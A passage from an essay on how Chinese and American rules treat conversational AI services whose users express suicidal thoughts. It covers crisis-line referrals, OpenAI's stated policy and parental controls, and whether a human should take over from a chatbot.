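Conversational AI services already face cases like Tom's among their ordinary users, although they can only talk and send messages. American law on these services is narrower than China's. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California and concludes that the American approach lets people decide what relationships they want with AI, with intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Both states require companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services. Just Security argues that the United States should also treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages.

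OpenAI said in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT directed users who expressed suicidal intent to professional help, such as a crisis line. The company said it was not reporting self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month it introduced parental controls that could notify parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress.

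These arrangements differ in who decides to involve another person. A chatbot that gives a man the number of a crisis line leaves the decision to him, which respects his choice but may achieve nothing if he is too desperate to call. China's rule requires the provider to contact someone even if he objects. This is more paternalistic, and it could go badly if his emergency contact is the person he fears. The withdrawn takeover rule would have put him in touch with a human at once. That step alone would not have informed his family, but the draft also required the provider to contact them.

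Safety and Ho's relational argument both support a human takeover as long as trained people are better at helping than machines. If a chatbot became better at keeping people alive, safety alone would favour leaving the man with the chatbot. Ho's argument would still give some reason to put him in touch with a person, because he may want somebody to care whether he lives. But he could die if a rule forced him to change to a less effective helper, so it would be better to keep the chatbot available and offer him a person as well.
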